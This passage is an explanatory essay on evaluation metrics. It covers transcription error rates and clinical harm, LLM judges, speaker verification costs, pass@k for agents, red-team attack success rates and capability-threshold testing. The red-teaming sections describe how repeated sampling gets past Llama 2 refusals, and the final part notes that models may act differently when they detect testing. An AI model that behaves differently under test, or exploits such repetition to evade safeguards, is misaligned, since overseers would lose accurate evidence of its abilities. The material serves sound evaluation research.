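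The ranking also changes with recording length. ElevenLabs is behind Cohere on short clips but more than two points ahead on long ones. On long recordings, Canary Qwen loses its advantage over Parakeet TDT and runs about 26 times slower than on short clips. A hospital should start with the ranking for long recordings, since its consultations last minutes.

Neither metric is a complete guide to which system to buy. The leaderboard measures speed on batches of up to 64 clips, so its speed figure doesn't measure how long one doctor would wait for a live transcript. The best recogniser on short clips leads the next by only 0.05 points, and many leads on the leaderboard are fragile.

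### Speakers whom the average hides

A speech recogniser can improve on average while getting worse for some of its users. In a constructed example, 95% of the words in a test come from patients with typical speech and 5% from patients with a speech disorder. Recogniser A has a word error rate of 5% for the first group and 40% for the second, which gives 6.75% overall. Recogniser B has rates of 4% and 50%, which gives 6.3%. B ranks higher, but it makes one error for every two words spoken by patients with a speech disorder.

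*Beyond Word Error Rate* used four recognisers and about 185,000 speech samples from five collections, including recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder affecting control of the speech muscles. The researchers estimated how the error in each sample varied with its background noise and length, and with the speaker's age, sex, native language and type of speech, after allowing for differences between recognisers and between collections.

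Samples of atypical speech had high average error, and the error was similar across the four recognisers. This suggests that a buyer would do little for those patients by switching to another of these recognisers. Samples from women and non-native speakers were comparatively easy to recognise, but that may reflect who was in the collections, so it isn't a reason to skip testing on accented speech.

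The researchers also argue that word error rate conceals such differences more than other metrics do. Their statistical model explained only 4% of the variation in word error rate between samples, but 29% of the variation in a metric that gives a wrong word more weight if its meaning is far from that of the right one. The 4% may be low partly because short samples have noisy error rates. Each error in a two-word sample adds 50 percentage points, and the rate has no upper limit. A hospital can still use word error rate to compare groups if it pools the errors of all speakers in each group, which removes much of this noise. The study reports statistical effects instead of a rate for each group, so the hospital can't use it to estimate how large a gap to expect.

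### When someone acts on the transcript

Researchers have doubted for more than twenty years that fewer word errors mean better results for whoever uses the transcript. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, cite two early findings. Wang, Acero and Chelba showed in 2003 that a system can extract details of a request, such as a destination or date, more accurately despite a higher word error rate. In 2013, Favre and colleagues found that word error rate was a poor guide to how well people could pick out decisions from a transcript. Both findings make sense if only a few words matter to the task.

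Ellis and colleagues tested this more directly using clinical transcripts. The 298 mistranscribed utterances came from 21 real follow-up calls that an AI agent conducted after cataract surgery and from 21 mock primary care consultations. The two clinicians, eye doctors with seven and eight years of experience, labelled the impact of each error as none, minimal or significant. They agreed 79% of the time, which corresponds to a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then met to settle their disagreements.

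The researchers compared 28 existing metrics with the agreed labels on 278 of the pairs, leaving out the other 20, which differed only in filler words. The table shows how closely some of the metrics followed the doctors' ordering, measured by *Kendall's tau*, a rank correlation. A value of 0 means no relationship, and the signs are adjusted so that higher is better.

| Metric | What it compares | Kendall's tau |
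|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | Words | 0.21 |
| Character error rate | Characters | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | Meaning, word by word | 0.23 |
| BLEURT | Quality, as predicted by a model trained on human ratings | 0.37 |
| Clinical BLEURT | The same, with further training on medical notes | 0.38 |
| Best inference model | Whether each sentence implies the other | 0.42 |

Word error rate was somewhat informative, since it was about 15 points higher, on average, for errors with a significant impact than for errors with no impact. The best metrics were roughly twice as closely related to the labels as word error rate was, but they were still far from reliable, and training on medical notes hardly helped.

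The study's correlations might be lower than they would be in practice, for two reasons. With only three labels, even a metric that separated them perfectly would score below 1 on the usual version of Kendall's tau. The researchers also left out perfect transcripts and deliberately added utterances with high error rates. In everyday use, many utterances are transcribed without errors, and an error rate of 0% correctly indicates no impact. But a hospital already knows that a perfect transcript is harmless. It needs a metric that can tell harmful errors from harmless ones, and the study tested for this ability.

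In one pair of examples, all 28 metrics scored a harmless error as worse than a clinically significant one. In the first, a doctor asks a patient who is short of breath about swelling of the lips and throat, because a closing throat could be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The patient answers "not throat" but reports feeling something in the lips. The recogniser transcribes "not throat" as "not so". The utterance has a word error rate of only 12%, but the doctors who judged the error's impact considered it significant because the transcript no longer rules out the dangerous symptom. In the second, a patient with no nausea says "been feeling fine actually", which the recogniser transcribes as "it's sitting fine actually". This error has no impact, but the word error rate is 33%. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it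 happens.

### A language model as the judge of harm

Ellis and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label the errors. They used 218 of the pairs to improve its instructions automatically and 30 to choose between versions of those instructions. The scoring penalised the model most heavily for labelling a significant error harmless. On the remaining 50 pairs, the model matched the doctors' agreed labels 90% of the time (95% interval 82% to 96%). The two doctors' original labels matched the agreed ones 94% and 80% of the time.

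This is a good result, especially since the doctors, unlike the judge, had helped set the labels. But a hospital cares most about the dangerous errors, and the test contained few of them. The scores published for each label imply that 13 of the 50 errors had a significant impact and that the judge identified 11 of them. One doctor had originally identified 11 and the other eight. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the judge's catch rate runs from about 55% to 98%, so the hospital can't tell whether the judge would miss one dangerous error in fifty or almost half of them.

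The result also depends on the model. With the same instructions and five runs each, Gemini had an average kappa of 0.79, Grok 4 had 0.64 and GPT-5 had 0.46. The researchers had tuned the instructions for Gemini, so this isn't a fair ranking of the three models. But it shows that a hospital that replaces the model needs to test the judge again.

The instructions contain medical judgements that another hospital might reject. For example, they class a change from "once a day" to "twice a day" as a minor error. That may be reasonable for most answers in a cataract follow-up call, but it would be dangerous for a patient taking a blood thinner.

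A hospital could still save time by using such a judge to sort a large sample of its own transcripts. Clinicians would then read every error the judge flags as significant and a random selection of the rest. Without the random selection, the hospital could not find out how many dangerous errors the judge misses.

### What other replacements miss

Several newer metrics are designed to measure changes in meaning. *Meaning-distance scores* use a language model to turn the reference transcript and the system's transcript each into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and measure how far apart the two lists are. SemDist, for example, compares whole sentences.

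These scores match people's opinions of a transcript more closely than word error rate does. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a French dataset in which people read a correct transcript and chose the better of two faulty ones. The table shows how often each metric scored the readers' choice as better.

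| Metric | Agreement when readers were unanimous | Ties | Agreement on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 63% | 23% | 49% |
| Character error rate | 77% | 17% | 60% |
| SemDist, best version | 90% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 94% | – | 79% |

Many of word error rate's failures in the table are ties, which are common for single sentences because two transcripts often contain the same number of errors. Excluding ties, word error rate gave the better score to the transcript that readers unanimously preferred about 82% of the time, and character error rate did so about 93% of the time. Ties are rare over thousands of sentences, so the table is more useful for choosing between two versions of a sentence than for ranking recognisers.

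A meaning-distance score also depends on how the evaluator computes it. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement between SemDist and unanimous readers ranged from 59% to 90%, depending on the language model and how the evaluator combined the numbers for separate words. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same model and method.

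In *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors*, Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026) say they know of no evidence for a universal threshold at which a score becomes acceptable. They tried to make SemDist easier to interpret by counting how many words someone would have to correct before the score fell below a threshold. The count agreed with unanimous readers 68% of the time at the best threshold they found, compared with 89% for SemDist alone. They chose that threshold to fit the same readers' judgments, so agreement might be lower on other data.

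For a hospital, the greatest weakness of these scores is that two sentences can be similar in overall meaning and still differ on the point that matters. In the throat example, BERTScore gave the faulty transcript 0.97 out of 1. Lu and colleagues give the example of "depart at fifteen" and "depart at fifty", where a small change would make a traveller miss a train.

*Question-answering metrics* test that kind of detail. A language model answers questions from the faulty transcript, and the score depends on how many answers are wrong. Errors that no question covers don't affect the score, and there is no common scale for comparing a wrong answer about a departure time with one about a name. Lu and colleagues reproduce results for one such metric, AER, in which the largest Whisper model got only 2.3% of the words wrong on audiobook recordings but had an AER of 25%. Most of that 25% is probably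 background error from the questions or from the model that answers them. The metric is also expensive because it needs four calls to a language model for each transcript.

*Language-model judges* can consider context that a fixed formula ignores, which may be why GPT-4.1 came closest to the French readers' choices. But a judge's size and quality matter. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, agreed with unanimous readers only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Judges can also change their scores when someone rewords the instructions or repeats the run. Even when a judge picks the better of two transcripts, both may be unsafe.

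*SITAR*, the metric that Lu and colleagues propose, aims to give a judge's assessment without the cost and the variation. Software first finds the places where the transcript differs from the reference. Each difference belongs to one of three levels:

- Level 0 changes only the wording.
- Level 1 changes what a listener understands, but not the intended outcome.
- Level 2 changes the outcome, such as a decision or an action.

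The most severe difference sets the base score, and the others add a limited amount:

S = β + (1/3) × Q

Here β is the level of the most severe difference, adjusted by a third of a level in borderline cases. Q rises with the number of other differences but stays below 1. Dividing S by 7/3 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. One clear level 2 error therefore scores 0.86, while ten clear level 1 errors score less than 0.57. Word error rate would usually rank these two transcripts in the opposite order.

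Lu and colleagues had language models label 12,347 pairs of transcripts in this way, then trained a much smaller model to predict the score directly. This smaller model always gives the same pair the same score. It can rank recognisers differently from word error rate. On audiobooks, it rated a small Whisper model above a large version of wav2vec 2.0, an older recogniser, even though Whisper made more word errors (4.0% against 2.9%).

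To check the scores, the researchers wrote 11 faulty versions of each of 30 English sentences and had two doctoral students label the severity of the errors. SITAR put an average of 84% of the pairs in the same order as the final labels. This figure may be somewhat generous, because the researchers used the metric's own predictions to choose the 30 sentences from 35 candidates and used a model's prediction to help settle the label where the students disagreed.

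The scores also separate the error levels less cleanly than the formula implies. Transcripts with a single level 1 error scored 0.52 on average, and those with a single level 2 error scored 0.66. The middle half of the scores ran from 0.39 to 0.64 for the first group and from 0.57 to 0.76 for the second. A transcript that scores 0.6 could belong to either group, so a hospital couldn't use the score as a safety cut-off. The test didn't involve clinicians, who might define a changed outcome differently.

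All these metrics require a correct transcript, so a hospital can use them to test a recogniser but not to find errors in a new consultation. Recognisers report their confidence in each word, but this may be a poor guide to what a clerk should check. In Kuhn and Zimmermann's small English test, the correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from 0.11 to 0.52 across nine recognisers. The hospital would need separate flagging software, or at least a test of whether low confidence catches enough of the recogniser's dangerous errors.

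### Speaker verification has the decision built in

The metric for speaker verification has long accounted for the consequences of mistakes. The system compares two recordings and decides whether the same person is speaking in both. A miss occurs when it rejects a true match, and a false alarm occurs when it accepts a recording of someone else.

NIST has run public evaluations of this technology since the 1990s. It scores the decisions with a *detection cost function*:

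Cost = C_miss × P_target × P_miss + C_fa × (1 − P_target) × P_fa

C_miss and C_fa are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, and P_miss and P_fa are the system's rates of each error. P_target is the assumed share of comparisons in which the speaker is the same. Dividing this formula by C_miss + C_fa gives regret at the corresponding cost ratio, so the two differ only in scale.

In its 2008 evaluation, NIST set the cost of a miss at 10, the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the share of true matches at 1%. A system that rejected everyone would have a cost of 10 × 0.01, or 0.1. NIST divides each system's cost by this figure, so a normalised cost of 1 means the system is no better than rejecting everyone.

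The weights given to the two errors and the assumed share of true matches strongly affect when a system should accept a match. Under the 2008 values, it should accept one if the recordings are at least 9.9 times as likely to come from one speaker as from two. In 2010, NIST gave the two errors equal weight in its main test and reduced the assumed share of true matches to 0.1%, which raised the required ratio to 999. A bank that uses voices to identify callers would need to choose its own values, based on how often impostors call and how much a successful one could steal.

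The evaluations distinguish two versions of the cost. The *actual cost* uses the decisions the system makes at the threshold set before the test. The *minimum cost* uses whichever threshold turns out to be best for the test data, which the evaluator can find only by looking at the correct answers. In a constructed example with the 2008 values, two systems have these results:

| | Misses | False alarms | Normalised cost |
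|---|---|---|---|
| System X, actual | 5% | 3.0% | 0.35 |
| System X, minimum | 10% | 0.5% | 0.15 |
| System Y, actual | 10% | 1.2% | 0.22 |
| System Y, minimum | 12% | 0.8% | 0.20 |

X is better at telling speakers apart, as its lower minimum cost shows, but its threshold is badly set. A buyer should therefore choose X only with enough labelled recordings to reset the threshold, and choose Y if the systems have to be used as delivered.

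A transcript has no comparable cost function, because people use it for many different decisions. But the hospital's flagging software makes a single yes/no decision about each transcript, so the hospital can calculate the actual and minimum costs of those decisions. If the actual cost is much higher than the minimum, the hospital should try a new threshold before paying for different software.

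## Scoring repeated attempts in capability and safety tests

When an AI system gets more than one attempt at a task, its score depends on how many attempts the testers allow and how they combine the results. Three metrics are common:

| Metric | What it measures | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Chance that a single attempt succeeds | A user who gets one try |
| pass@k | Chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds | A user who can check k answers and keep the best, or a developer worried about an attacker who needs one success |
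| pass^k | Chance that all k attempts succeed | A service that must work every time |

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

### Two agents with the same average

In a constructed example, agent A solves each of ten tasks half the time. Agent B always solves five of the tasks and never solves the other five.

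| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A programmer who can run three drafts through reliable tests should choose A, because at least one draft will usually work. A company that needs the same task done correctly three times in a row should choose B and give it only the five tasks it can do.

Testers have to compute pass@k and pass^k for each task before averaging. Putting B's 50% average into the formulas would wrongly give 87.5% and 12.5%. For a given average, pass@k is highest and pass^k is lowest when every task has the same success rate.

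Pass^k applies to repeated attempts at one task, not to a series of different tasks. If three customers each bring a random task from the ten, B satisfies all three 12.5% of the time, the same as A.

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, recommend pass@k for work such as writing code or generating ideas, where a person can pick the best of several outputs. The person has to be able to recognise a good output. Someone who gets three different answers about a drug dose may not be able to tell which is right, so pass@1 is the better guide for such questions.

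The pass^k metric matters when one failed attempt makes the whole series a failure, for example because the customer leaves. For a customer who makes 20 payments to have a 95% chance of seeing no failure, each payment must succeed about 99.7% of the time. But if an agent pays 1,000 invoices and each failed payment costs $10 to correct, the expected cost depends only on pass@1. El Filali and Bedar therefore overgeneralize when they call pass^k the true measure of readiness for agents that work without supervision.

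### Estimating the scores from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows p exactly, so testers run the agent n times on a task and count the successes, s. The standard estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate of pass@k is the share of those choices that contain at least one success, and the estimate of pass^k is the share that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 4 of 10 runs and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three runs. Twenty of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83.3%. Four contain only successes, so pass^3 is 3.3%.

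The pass@k estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Milletarì and Kundu credit pass^k and its estimator to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for customer-service agents. Both estimators are *unbiased*, meaning that estimates from many repeats of the whole test would average out to the true value.

Putting the observed success rate, s/n, into the formulas for known p makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high on average. This happens because the calculation allows the same run to be drawn more than once, and a repeated run adds no new result. In the example, this method gives 78.4% for pass@3 and 6.4% for pass^3.

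Unbiased estimates can still be very unstable, especially when k is close to n. The table shows estimates of pass^8 from ten runs.

| Successes in 10 runs | Unbiased estimate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 20% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

If 8 of 10 runs succeed, only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs avoids both failures, so the estimated chance that eight runs all succeed is 2.2%. With 9 successes, the estimate rises ninefold to 20%.

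Suppose the agent's true success rate is 80%, so that its true pass^8 is 16.8%. Over many sets of ten runs, the unbiased estimates average 16.8%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The shortcut averages 28.7% and varies about as much. More runs reduce these errors. With 80 successes in 100 runs, the unbiased formula gives 15.6% and the shortcut gives 16.8%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

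*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, and interprets its estimated pass^8 of 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. Ten runs are too few for such a precise claim. The 95% interval for the agent's success rate runs from about 44% to 97.5%, so pass^8 could be anywhere from under 1% to about 82%.

Their own test of a customer-support agent has a milder version of the problem. They ran it 16 times on each combination of a task and a simulated customer's personality. On the task of checking whether a customer could get a refund, pass@1 ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 and pass^8 from 0.23 to 0.50. The lower values come from 14 successes in 16 runs and the higher values from 15, so one run accounts for the whole difference. On two other tasks the agent succeeded every time and scored 1.00 for every k,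 though 16 successes don't prove that it never fails.

More runs help only if they are independent, an assumption *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states for both pass@k and pass^k. El Filali and Bedar warn that files left over from one run can help an agent in the next, and a full disk can make several runs fail together. Testers should therefore reset the environment before every attempt.

### The 97% and 34% that nobody measured

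Writers on AI agents often illustrate the difference between the metrics with an agent that has a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 34%. El Filali and Bedar, citing a 2025 article by Philipp Schmid, correctly present these figures as hypothetical. If an agent rebooked a flight successfully 70% of the time, its chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%, and its chance of three successes would be 0.7³ = 34.3%. But *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) introduces the same figures with the words "empirical testing reveals", without naming an agent or a test.

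The mistake matters because the 63-point gap is the largest possible for an agent with an average success rate of 70% and independent attempts. An agent that always solves seven tasks out of ten and never solves the others scores 70% on both metrics. So does an agent that fails only when the airline's booking system is down, if the system is down on 30% of days and all three attempts are made on the same day. Testers have to run a real agent repeatedly on each task to find out where it falls between these extremes.

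Milletarì and Kundu found that additional training, which raised their model's average success rate on banking support tasks, also raised pass@1 in four other kinds of business by 4 to 9 percentage points. Across all five, however, pass@5 showed no clear difference and pass@20 was almost the same. Estimates of pass^k also rose. They conclude that the training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes. A company that runs each task once would therefore benefit from the new version, while one that can check twenty attempts and keep the best would gain little.

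### What an attack success rate estimates

*Red teaming* means trying to make an AI system misbehave, usually to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Its usual metric is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed in drawing out forbidden behaviour, as judged by a person, a language model or a simple rule. Developers use the rate to show that a new model is safer than an old one, and researchers use it to show that one attack works better than another.

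Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often can't support these claims. They work out which quantity, or estimand, each published rate estimates. Their analogy is a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the 65% is survival after two years and the 40% after three, the comparison doesn't show that the new treatment is better, and adding patients wouldn't help.

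To define the estimand for an attack, testers have to specify which responses count as forbidden, what attackers ask for, and what resources they have, including the number of tries. A comparison of two rates is sound if it meets two conditions:

- *Conceptual coherence*: it makes sense to compare the two estimands.
- *Measurement validity*: each rate is an accurate measurement of its estimand.

The metric's name is misleading because published rates usually count requests instead of attempts. Testers who try several attacks on each request can also combine the results in different ways. For example, if they try three attacks on ten forbidden requests and each attack works on a different three, the best single attack has a success rate of 30%, but at least one attack works on 90% of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "top-1" for the first kind of figure and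 others use it for the second. Some researchers also tune an attack on the same requests they test it on, which makes it look stronger than it would be on new ones.

These criticisms don't apply when a red team only wants examples of bad behaviour to fix, because it doesn't need a rate. One confirmed success is also enough to show that a behaviour is possible.

### One try against the best of 392

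One comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examine comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. The paper reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests to a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, compared with 31% for an established attack. For the new attack, Huang and colleagues collected 392 responses to each request and judged the one that a scoring model rated most promising, but they judged a single response to each request for the established attack.

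That difference alone could produce a large gap. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attack is better. Responses are also only one measure of an attacker's effort, and the established attack had already used 500 rounds of computation on each request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that gives both attacks 392 chances.

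Comparing attacks that had different numbers of tries can still be informative when the one with fewer tries does better. More tries can only raise the chance of at least one success. If an attack allowed one try succeeds on more requests than one allowed 392, and both are tested on the same requests with an accurate judge, the difference in tries can't explain the result.

To find out how much repetition contributes, Chouldechova and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

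The reason is the same as for agents A and B. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it also gave a small chance of success to others that had almost none. The average success rate hardly changed, but the successes spread over more requests. A request with a 2% chance of success per response has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

They then tested repetition without any special attack. They took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' earlier comparison of 17 attacks and put each one, unaltered, to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times. The judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, a single unaltered request had succeeded 31% of the time on this model. The best attack had reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most others were below 60%.

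Chouldechova and colleagues didn't have exactly the same judge, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But the result shows that a high best-of-50 rate is weak evidence that an attack is clever. They recommend that anyone reporting a best-of-many rate for a new attack show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of tries.

The number of tries should match the situation the developer is worried about. A company that blocks accounts after a few suspicious requests needs the rate for a few tries. People who download an open model can try as often as they like, so its developer needs the rate for a large number. The single-response rate is the right one for ordinary users who might get a harmful answer by accident.

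One experiment can cover all of these cases if the testers record the result of every attempt. The pass@k estimator then gives the success rate for any number of attempts up to the number recorded, as long as the attempts are independent. Without such records, testers often can't correct an unfair comparison afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

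### Harmful requests that aren't harmful

Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to cover 16 kinds of violations of AI companies' usage policies, ten for each. But some of the requests are harmless, such as one in the "adult content" category that asks for tips on using dating apps. Answering that request is appropriate but still raises the attack success rate.

The same problem undermines a more serious claim. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's rules against such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests with the policy probably in force at the time and found that answering one would clearly violate it, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. Several requests are questions about whether the model *can* do something forbidden, and a model could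 truthfully answer yes without doing it. In Chu and colleagues' published sample answers, Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation.

Other reviewers might classify some of the borderline requests differently, but the 80% still can't show that the models often break the policy. Neither can the 83% from plain repetition, because it comes from the same 160 requests. That figure is useful for comparing repetition with other attacks on those requests, but not for judging how dangerous the model is.

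Comparisons between categories are even less reliable. If a model has a higher success rate for adult content than for crime, this may be because the requests about adult content were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the two rates would make sense if both sets of requests were representative samples of what real users ask.

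### When the judge makes mistakes

Even with suitable requests and equal numbers of tries, errors by the judge can create a difference between two equally safe models. For a single response per request, the expected result is

Measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true success rate is 50% for both models and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The TPR and FPR in the table follow from their figures.

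| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The judge accounts for the whole 14-point difference that makes Model B look much less safe. This can happen even when the same judge scores both models with the same overall accuracy. As with a faulty answer key, the errors cancel only if they affect both models equally.

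Real judges do treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response but rarely made that mistake with other models. In the same paper, the choice of judge reversed a ranking:

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
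| Language model | 64% | 36% |

A buyer who wanted the safer model would choose Haiku based on one judge's results and Sonnet based on the other's. The figures don't show which judge is right.

False positives distort the measured success rate most when true successes are rare. In a constructed example, a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successes. If a developer halves the true success rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 6.7% to 5.9%. About 85% of the attacks still counted as successes are errors by the judge.

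Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely, because the judge could mistake any harmless response for a success. Suppose a judge misjudges 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent. If a model gives 50 harmless responses to a request, there is a 39% chance that the judge will count at least one as a success.

It isn't clear how much the judge's errors affected the experiments with Llama 2. When Chouldechova and colleagues had a separate scoring model pick one response per request and judged only that response, the success rate was only modestly lower. This suggests that random errors by the judge weren't the main cause of the high rates. But the scoring model and the judge had the same kind of training, so they may have made the same mistakes.

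Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and, where relevant, each attack. To measure them, people have to label a sample of each model's responses. Testers can then correct a single-response rate by rearranging the formula:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%, which is the true rate.

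The correction is unreliable when successes are rare. In the example with a true rate of 1%, the measured rate is 5.85%, so estimating the false-positive rate as 6% instead of 5% would make the corrected success rate negative. It would be safer to use the judge as a filter, as in the clinical transcription example, and have people read every response it flags. The judge would flag about 58 of 1,000 responses, including nine of the ten that are harmful.

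## Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

An attack success rate doesn't show how much damage people could do by getting a model to misbehave. That depends on what the model can do, so many developers test for dangerous abilities and set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. For example, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can discover new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, given suitable tools but no step-by-step human guidance. No single test measures this ability directly, so someone has to judge from a set of scores whether the model has it.

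### How these tests differ from a speech recognition test

| | Speech recognition test | Capability or safety test |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as correct | Words that match a human transcript | Completing a task, or not doing something forbidden |
| Does the sample mirror normal use? | It should | Usually not |
| Average or best performance | Average | Best performance for abilities, worst behaviour for safety |
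| Effort spent on elicitation | Little | As much as a serious attacker might spend |
| Which error is worse | Depends on the use | Usually missing a real danger |
| Might the system behave differently in a test? | No | Yes |

Most capability tests set a goal that the model either reaches or doesn't. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, for example, the model has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In safety tests, the model instead does well by refusing or by leaving something undone. Speech transcripts are usually partly right, so word error rate counts errors word by word rather than marking the whole transcript right or wrong.

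Testers choose tasks that matter to a particular threat, such as taking over a company's network. Hardly any users try to do this, so a sample of ordinary requests would barely test the ability. The score doesn't estimate how often anything happens in normal use. A hospital testing a speech recogniser, by contrast, should use recordings that resemble its own consultations.

People use a recogniser's everyday output, so its average performance is informative. But if the concern is that a criminal could use a model to attack a bank, the average user's result matters much less than the best result a determined user could get. Safety testers look for the model's worst behaviour for the same reason.

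Testing for a dangerous ability takes much more elicitation than testing a speech recogniser, which usually transcribes each recording once at its normal settings. Testers try different prompts, add tools and allow long or repeated attempts. They also have to get around refusals, because a model that declines a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. For a test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results from a version of the model with reduced safety training.

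Gekker and colleagues write that missing a dangerous ability can lead a developer to release a model that causes serious harm. They also write that an overly strict test can hold back a useful model, and people may then ignore the test when it detects a real danger. Missing a danger is usually worse because some of the possible harms are irreversible.

Finally, a language model may detect that it is being tested and act differently, which can distort its scores for both ability and safety. A recogniser does not have this problem, because it processes a test recording like any other.

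### From a threat to a verdict

Gekker and colleagues describe an official who wants to know whether an AI system would enable ordinary software developers to attack the power stations or other critical infrastructure where they work. The steps below adapt that example, using invented numbers.

1. Describe the threat. The attackers are employees who can program and know the network, but have no training in security.
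2. Choose a proxy task, a safe substitute for the real attack. It should test something the attackers need and can't already do. Here, the model has to spread malicious code from one computer to others in a simulated network.
3. Fix the cut-off before testing. Suppose the official considers the system dangerous if it can do this undetected by standard security software in 10% of attempts.
4. Elicit the model's best performance, with the tools, time and number of tries that the attackers could have.
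5. Add a safety margin. If better tools might double the success rate before the next test, the cut-off for this test should be 5%.
6. Reach a verdict by comparing the confidence interval with the cut-off. If the whole interval is above it, the model has crossed the cut-off. If the whole interval is below, the testers have ruled out that success rate under the conditions they tested. If the interval includes the cut-off, the result is unsettled.

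The official should also decide beforehand what to do if the result is inconclusive. If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, it is sensible to apply the safeguards by default until a larger test rules the ability out.

A proxy task can easily test the wrong ability. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can find new security flaws, so they give it a program with a known flaw. The model may succeed by remembering the flaw from training or looking it up online. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup, but real attackers would have that access.

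The safety margin covers things the testers couldn't try. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out an approach for Google DeepMind in which each capability threshold corresponds to a measurable test score. They warn that an attacker may put in much more effort than the testers did, so an attack could succeed even if the testers failed to cause harm. To compensate, they give their own red team advantages when it tests safeguards, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give another reason for a margin: dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

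### How much a larger budget can reveal

A model may fail a task only because the testers stopped it too early. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than usual and let each model submit many answers in one attempt. The table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the larger one.

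| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

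The gains on the first two benchmarks varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On TerminalBench, the budget grew by little more than a third and all six models were still improving at the end, so the small gain doesn't mean that they had reached their limit. In a separate set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. A low score at a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a model can't hack.

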